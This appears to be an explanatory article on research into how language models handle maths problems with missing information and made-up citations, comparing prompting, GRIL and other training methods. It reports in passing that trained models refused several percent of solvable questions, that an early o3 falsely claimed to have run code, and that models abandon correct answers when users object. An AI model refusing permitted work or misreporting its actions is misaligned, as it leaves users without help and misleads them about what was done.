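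Qiu and colleagues deleted a necessary sentence from each of 865 school maths problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, identified 4.6% of them as incomplete. A warning that information might be missing raised this to 45.7%. The same warning raised the rate for the newer and slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B from 52.6% to 88.9%.

The 4.6% figure is doubtful. The researchers write that the unwarned model got no hint, but their example prompt tells the model to answer "insufficient information" if anything is missing. In another of their tests, the untrained 1.5B model identified 41.9% of incomplete problems. The warning may therefore have helped less than the jump from 4.6% suggests.

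Warnings also work on larger reasoning models. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested a 14-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. They prompted each model to check first whether it had all the information it needed, then to state what was missing or, if nothing was, to answer as briefly as possible. Abstention on incomplete questions rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for the R1-trained model and from 21.1% to 65.8% for Qwen3. Accuracy on solvable questions fell by about 3 percentage points for each model. The request for brevity may have caused some of that loss, since it also shortened the reasoning.

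Advice about prompts goes out of date quickly. In *When Not to Answer*, Saadat, Sogir and colleagues (2024) tested five prompts on four models from the GPT-4 family, using 1,000 solvable maths problems and an unsolvable version of each. The questions were multiple choice, and every prompt included an instruction to choose "I don't know" if a question lacked information. Adding other instructions helped some models and hurt others. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's overall accuracy from 75.6% to 85.6% but lowered GPT-4o's from 97.7% to 87.9%, and it made both models abstain more on problems they could have solved.

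Reasoning in steps didn't always expose the gap either. In one example, Paige has 43 maths problems and 12 science problems for homework and finishes 44 of them at school. GPT-4 calculated 55 − 44 = 11 and answered that she had 11 maths problems left. Eleven is the total left in both subjects, and the number of maths problems left could be anything from 0 to 11.

### Training a model to stop and ask

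Qiu and colleagues also trained small models to ask for what was missing. Their method, called GRIL (Grounded Reasoning via Interactive Reinforcement Learning), turns each problem into a short conversation:

1. Software deletes a sentence containing a number from a maths problem, and a language model checks that nobody could solve the rest without it.
2. The model in training reads the shortened problem. It can either solve it or write "insufficient information".
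3. If it gives an answer, it earns nothing, and the software tells it that the answer is incorrect and to try again.
4. If it writes "insufficient information", the software supplies the deleted sentence, and the model solves the completed problem.

A conversation has at most four turns. Half of the training problems include all the information needed to solve them, and the model loses 2 points if it asks for more on one of these.

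On an incomplete problem, if asking and answering correctly each have a base reward of 1, the total is

reward = 0.3 × 0.5ᵏ + 0.7 × s

where k is the number of turns the model wastes before asking, and s is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the model reads the shortened problem about James and answers 540 metres. The software rejects this, so the model asks on its second turn. It learns that James trains 3 times a week and answers 540 again, this time with support:

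0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85

Asking immediately would have earned a reward of 1.0, and asking on the third turn would have earned 0.775. A model that kept answering 540 without asking would earn nothing, whereas it would earn a reward in training that scores only the final answer. When the problem is complete, a correct answer earns 1, but asking a needless question first subtracts 2, for a total of −1.

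The halving mostly makes replies shorter. Removing it lengthened replies from 472 to 838 tokens on average. The model then identified slightly fewer incomplete problems (89.4% instead of 93.6%) but solved slightly more of them (65.9% instead of 61.7%).

The table compares GRIL with the warning and with supervised training on example conversations. "Solved" means the model reached the right answer, after asking if necessary.

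| | Qwen2.5-1.5B: gap identified | Qwen2.5-1.5B: solved | Qwen3-1.7B: gap identified | Qwen3-1.7B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.6% | 1.8% | 52.6% | 41.3% |
| Warning | 45.7% | 21.0% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Supervised training | 64.6% | 31.6% | 92.8% | 63.6% |
| GRIL | 90.8% | 61.6% | 96.5% | 72.8% |

GRIL helped the weaker model most. For Qwen3-1.7B, the warning alone came within 8 percentage points of GRIL on both measures. A Llama model with 3 billion weights identified about as many gaps with GRIL (80.4%) as with the warning (80.8%), though it solved somewhat more problems with GRIL.

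The trained models also did better on complete problems. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 52.0% to 69.7%, and the 3-billion-weight version from 77.1% to 83.7%. The researchers suggest that deciding whether a problem is solvable makes a model read it more carefully. But GRIL also trained the models to solve complete maths problems, which could explain the improvement by itself. Comparing GRIL with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems would help to separate the two explanations.

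Needless questions were rare. On an even mix of complete and incomplete problems, about 96% of the trained 1.5B model's claims that something was missing were correct, slightly more than before training. But such claims became about twice as common, so the share of complete problems wrongly flagged as incomplete rose from about 2.2% to about 3.5%. By the same calculation, that share fell from 2.5% to 1.7% for the 3B model.

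No model in these experiments had more than about 3 billion weights, so the gains may be smaller in large chatbots that already respond well to a warning. The training conversations are also unrealistically easy. The model only has to write "insufficient information", without naming what it needs, and the software always supplies the right sentence. When the researchers mixed irrelevant chat into the reply, the trained 1.5B model solved 47.2% of the problems, compared with 12.8% before training and 61.6% with clean replies after training.

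### Which replies earn a reward

Gu and colleagues designed a training method, Judge-Then-Solve, for models that detect a gap and answer anyway. The model must first list what the question provides, check whether anything is missing, and label the question answerable or unanswerable. If it chooses unanswerable, it must stop reasoning and explain why to the user. It gets 1 point for following this format and 1 for a reply that agrees with its label. If it meets both requirements, it gets another point for abstaining on an incomplete question or solving a complete one, and loses a point for abstaining on a complete one. Unsuccessful replies also gain or lose up to 0.1 points depending on their length.

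When a value is missing, a chatbot can sometimes help more by asking for it or giving a formula than by refusing. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1.0 for asking the user a question, 0.6 for a formula containing the unknown and 0.3 for a refusal. A definite answer that relies on an assumption loses 0.3 if the assumption is stated and 1.0 if it isn't.

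The next table applies the three sets of rules to possible replies about James. The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a column. For Judge-Then-Solve, the last three rows assume the model had declared the question answerable.

| Reply | GRIL | Judge-Then-Solve | Ask-Condition-Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The number of sessions is missing. How many does he do?" | up to 1.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
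| "There is insufficient information." | up to 1.0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| "180n metres, where n is the number of sessions" | 0 | about 2 | 0.6 |
| "If he trains three times a week, 540 metres" | 0 | about 2 | −0.3 |
| "540 metres" | 0 | about 2 | −1.0 |

Only Ask-Condition-Abstain scores the formula higher than the invented value. Even so, it seems to treat "if he trains three times a week, 540 metres" as a stated assumption and deduct points. The deduction makes sense when a reply mentions its assumption in passing and then presents 540 as settled, but it seems too harsh when the answer remains conditional.

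One of Gu and colleagues' examples shows what a refusal can leave out. Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats 2 slices herself, and the problem is to find how many slices are left. The reply correctly points out that the total number of slices is missing, and stops there. It could have added that if the pizza had N slices, 5N/12 − 2 are left, which is 3 slices for a pizza cut into 12. But the model that graded the training replies was instructed to count a formula like this as a failure to abstain.

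Judge-Then-Solve trained models to abstain when they detected a gap. Abstention on incomplete questions rose from 18.6% to 88.5% for the R1 model and from 21.1% to 72.4% for Qwen3, on tests that included history and medicine as well as maths. After training, both models abstained more than 99% of the time when they detected a gap. Qwen3 detected almost the same share of gaps as it had with the warning prompt (72.9% against 72.8%), so nearly all of its advantage over the prompt came from abstaining more often when it detected one.

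Tong and colleagues score a reply 0 if it makes an unstated assumption, 50 if it refuses, and 100 if it asks the user a question. On 274 incomplete problems, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 after their training, 48.7 after training that taught it only to refuse, and 8.7 after training on complete problems that rewarded only correct answers. When a prompt asked the model to express uncertainty, it scored 9.6, so asking for uncertainty in general may help much less than asking the model to look for missing information. The score uses the same categories as the training reward, which gives their method an advantage.

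The score of 8.7 is also relevant to the dispute about whether reinforcement learning makes models invent more. The same model had scored 22.8 before the answer-only training, and a larger Qwen3 model fell from 29.2 to 5.3. A Llama model rose from 3.3 to 6.2, but it started so low that it had little room to fall. The Qwen models had already had supervised training on the researchers' own data, so the answer-only training may have erased a recently learned behavior.

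### Looking facts up

No web page records how often James trains, but a search can fill a gap in the model's knowledge. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured how much this helps. (This is Dongyang Fan. Chenrui Fan led the missing-premise study.) They asked models questions about law, research, medicine and coding, followed each with two more, and required citations outside coding. An automatic judge then read the cited sources, including PDFs, and checked whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim. These are the failure rates for research questions:

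| | Faulty reference, no search | Faulty reference, with search | Unsupported claim, no search | Unsupported claim, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, search removed 82% of the faulty references and 65% of the unsupported claims. Claims with a faulty reference almost always counted as unsupported too. Among Opus's remaining claims, which cited genuine sources, the source did not support the claim about 74% of the time without search and 24% with it. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives about 66% and 49%.

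One reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model can therefore find a paper's title and summary without reading the page that contains the detail it needs. In one published example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed SimpleQA's questions cover facts that change over time, although the paper requires answers that don't change.

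An unsupported claim can still be true, and the judge made some mistakes. On more than 120 claims, it agreed with human reviewers 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions with search than without, and so did Opus on coding. Newer models have replaced both since February 2026, so current rates may be lower.

Search is probably most useful for real but obscure things. In a separate test without citations, models were more likely to decline to answer questions about made-up artworks and papers than about little-known real ones. Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest that a real item leaves traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile. The wrong Daindreth titles fit this pattern.

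### Giving the calculation to code

A model that can't do a calculation can write a program and have a computer run it. Saadat and colleagues mention this approach but didn't test it, because they excluded prompts that need outside tools. The case for it here rests on the failures it would avoid. A calculator's value for a cosine doesn't depend on the answer the user expects, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented value did. In the long procedures that models often got wrong, a correct program would carry out the last step as reliably as the first.

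Code can also reveal a missing number. If a program contains the line `distance = 3 * 60 * n` and nothing sets `n`, Python stops with an error. The model can avoid the error by adding `n = 3`, and the program will then correctly calculate 540 from an invented value. But the assumption is now on its own line, where a reader can find and change it.

Models can invent parts of a program too. In the HalluHard coding test without search, 25.7% of Opus's replies and 32.2% of GPT-5.2's contained a package, function or option that doesn't exist. Many questions were about obscure software libraries, so these rates probably don't apply to simple arithmetic. An invented function tends to cause an error when the program runs, which is easier to notice than a plausible wrong number. But no error appears if the model only claims to have run the code, as the early version of o3 did.

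### What the remedies cost

Judge-Then-Solve made the R1 model refuse 7.6% of solvable questions and Qwen3 refuse 5.3%; neither had refused any before. The share of correct answers fell by 5.0 percentage points for R1 and 4.1 for Qwen3. Gu and colleagues argue that these losses are justified where an unsupported answer could cause harm, as in medicine.

Whether it is worth it also depends on how often questions are incomplete. Let f be the share of incomplete questions, and suppose that each extra abstention on one is worth as much as a correct answer to a solvable question. For the R1 model, the method pays off if

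69.9 × f > 5.0 × (1 − f)

which means that f must be above about 6.7%. For Qwen3, the threshold is about 7.4%. A homework app where almost every problem is complete could lose more than it gained, while a service whose users often leave out symptoms or test results would probably benefit. If an unsupported answer does ten times as much harm as losing a correct one, the R1 threshold drops to about 0.7%.

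When Tong and colleagues raised the share of incomplete problems in the training data from 10% to 50%, the score for handling such problems rose from 28.3 to 53.2, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 82.1%. They settled on a 30% share of incomplete problems.

Questions also take up the user's time. GRIL's 2-point penalty discourages unnecessary ones, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure the burden on real users. Ask-Condition-Abstain gives its highest reward to a question even when a formula would let the user finish immediately, and its tests end before anyone answers the question.

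Users may also prefer a definite answer. If so, conditional answers have an advantage over refusals, because they give the user a number right away and show what it depends on.

### Checks a user can make

A user can ask for the inputs before asking for an answer: "List every number this calculation needs and mark any I haven't given you. Don't solve it yet." Judge-Then-Solve follows the same order. The prompt that told models to check their information first more than doubled abstention in both models. For James, the list should include the number of sessions a week.

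If the chatbot has already answered, the user can ask which numbers came from the question and which it assumed. DeepSeek-R1 usually noted the missing number in its chain of thought, so a model may be able to report the gap when asked. Its account can still be false, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 was, so it helps to check that each number the chatbot calls "given" appears in the original question. The user can also divide 540 by 180 to find the assumed 3, even if the chatbot denies assuming anything.

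Users need to calculate totals a second time, with a date and a definition next to every number. Repeating Gemini's small-boats subtraction without these labels gives the same wrong total, which makes it seem correct. Writing "to 1 August" beside the larger number and "July" beside the smaller one shows that one day is left over. For a long calculation, the user can ask for a program and run it, or check that the chatbot shows the program's actual output.

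When an answer cites a source, the user should open the source and look for the sentence that supports the claim. Search makes nonexistent sources much rarer, but even with search, about a quarter of the real sources Opus cited for research questions didn't support what it wrote. If the source is a book in a series, the user should check the volume number as well as the title.

Checking a doubtful claim in a new chat, without the earlier reasoning or a suggested answer, also helps. GPT-4 recognised most of its own false claims this way in the snowballing experiments. Staying in the same chat is riskier because the model can build on its earlier mistakes. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation. Replying "I don't think that's right" is a poor test, since models often abandon correct answers when a user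 objects.
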